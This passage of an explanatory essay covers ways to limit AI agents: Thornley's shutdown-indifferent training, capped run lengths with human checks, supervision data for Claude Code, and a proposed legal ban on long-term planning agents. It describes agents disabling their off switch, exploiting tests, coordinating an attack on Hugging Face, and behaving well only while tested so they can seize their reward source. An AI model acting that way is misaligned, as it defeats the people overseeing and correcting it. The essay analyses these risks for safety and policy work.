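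Suppose an agent finishes one job an hour. There is an even chance that somebody will switch it off after five hours; otherwise it runs for ten. It could spend the first hour disabling the switch, which nearly always works. An ordinary agent would disable the switch, because it expects almost 9 jobs if it does and 7.5 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for each run length. Disabling the switch means four jobs instead of five in a five-hour run, and nine instead of ten in a ten-hour run. The agent leaves the switch alone because disabling it is worse at both lengths, and the greater chance of a long run doesn't count in favour of disabling it.

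In 2024, Thornley and colleagues tested a way to train such agents. Simple agents collected coins on small grids, where pressing a button postponed the end of the episode. The more often an agent had already chosen a given episode length, the less reward it received for coins when it chose that length again. The best policy was therefore to vary the length at random and collect as many coins as possible whichever length came up. The agents learned to do this. The result shows that the method can work on simple agents, but not that a language model would keep such preferences in unfamiliar situations.

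The proposal limits one instrumental detour but not others, so an agent could still exploit its tests in runs of any length. The proposal conflicts less with commercial demand than MONA does, because it doesn't limit how far ahead an agent plans or how long it works. The main conflict would be with customers who want an agent to protect a long job from accidental interruptions, such as a server failure, because this agent would have no reason to spend effort on staying in operation.

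### Stopping for a human check

A cap on run length is simpler than any of these methods. The agent stops after a set time or number of actions, and a person checks its work before it continues. The cap doesn't change the planning horizon or the training, so an agent can still plan past the next check and leave files for itself to use afterwards. But the check gives the person a chance to notice a mistake or an exploit before more work depends on it.

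Some evidence suggests that this chance is worth having. In the experiment on code for graphics processors, the gap between visible and real improvements more than doubled between step 10 and step 100. The agents that attacked Hugging Face began exchanging messages three days before they broke in, so a daily check of those messages could have caught them. Neither case tests checkpoints, though, because a person would also have had to recognise the problem.

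Claude Code lets users choose how closely to supervise it. Anthropic's 2026 figures show that its longest turns had grown to over 45 minutes, and that new users let it act without asking permission in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which works only while somebody is watching.

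A cap measured in hours becomes weaker as models get faster. Suppose a person needs ten minutes to check half an hour of an agent's work, and the agent keeps working in the meantime. One person can then supervise three agents. If a newer model does four times as much in half an hour and checking that work takes forty minutes, one person cannot keep up with a single agent. A cap on the number of actions or lines of code would weaken less, but it would stop the faster agent every few minutes.

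Limits on how long an agent can run unsupervised face the strongest commercial pressure, because customers value an agent largely for the time it saves them. The length of tasks that models can complete is doubling every few months, so a fixed cap interrupts a growing share of the work. Developers can reduce these interruptions by requiring permission for particular actions, such as deleting files or sending messages, instead of stopping the agent at fixed times. Rahman and colleagues found that three-quarters of the unsafe actions in their recorded runs were irreversible, so such a rule would cover much of the damage if the software could recognise those actions in advance. Waymo limited where its cars could drive, rather than for how long, when it kept them off freeways.

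A pause is also only as safe as the state the agent stops in. A car can rely on short plans if each one ends in a safe standstill. An agent that pauses halfway through moving a company's database may leave it unusable until somebody answers, so designers have to choose stopping points where waiting does no harm.

### Restricting long-term planning agents by law

A developer who voluntarily accepts any of these limits may lose customers to one who doesn't, but a legal limit would apply to both. In *Science* in April 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents*. They define these as systems designed to prefer whichever plan they predict will better serve a given goal over a long time horizon.

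They worry that a very capable system of this kind could secure more reward by taking control of the reward's source and keeping people from interfering. They do not think testing can rule this out, because an agent that recognises a test may behave well until it is over, while a test realistic enough to deceive the agent may give it a real opportunity to cause harm. They therefore want controls to begin before such an agent exists. Governments would decide which capabilities are dangerous, estimate what resources a developer would need to produce them, and require developers to report those resources.

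No government is known to have adopted the ban. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, instead presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, regardless of how far ahead the model plans.

Computing operations are easier to count than planning horizons are to measure. Even with access to OpenAI Five's memory, researchers could only roughly estimate how far ahead it planned. An inspector could more easily check the optimisation horizon, since the discount factor and the length of training episodes are in the training code. But Krueger and colleagues' agents learned to act for later rewards even with a discount factor of zero, so the inspector would also have to examine how the developer chose which agents to keep.

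Commercial demand makes the boundary harder to draw. Companies now sell language-model agents for jobs that take hours, and some of these agents may meet the definition while others only respond to errors as they come up. A ban on all of them would remove products that people already use. A narrower ban would apply only above some level of capability, and legislators would have to set that level without relying on the test results that Cohen and colleagues consider untrustworthy.
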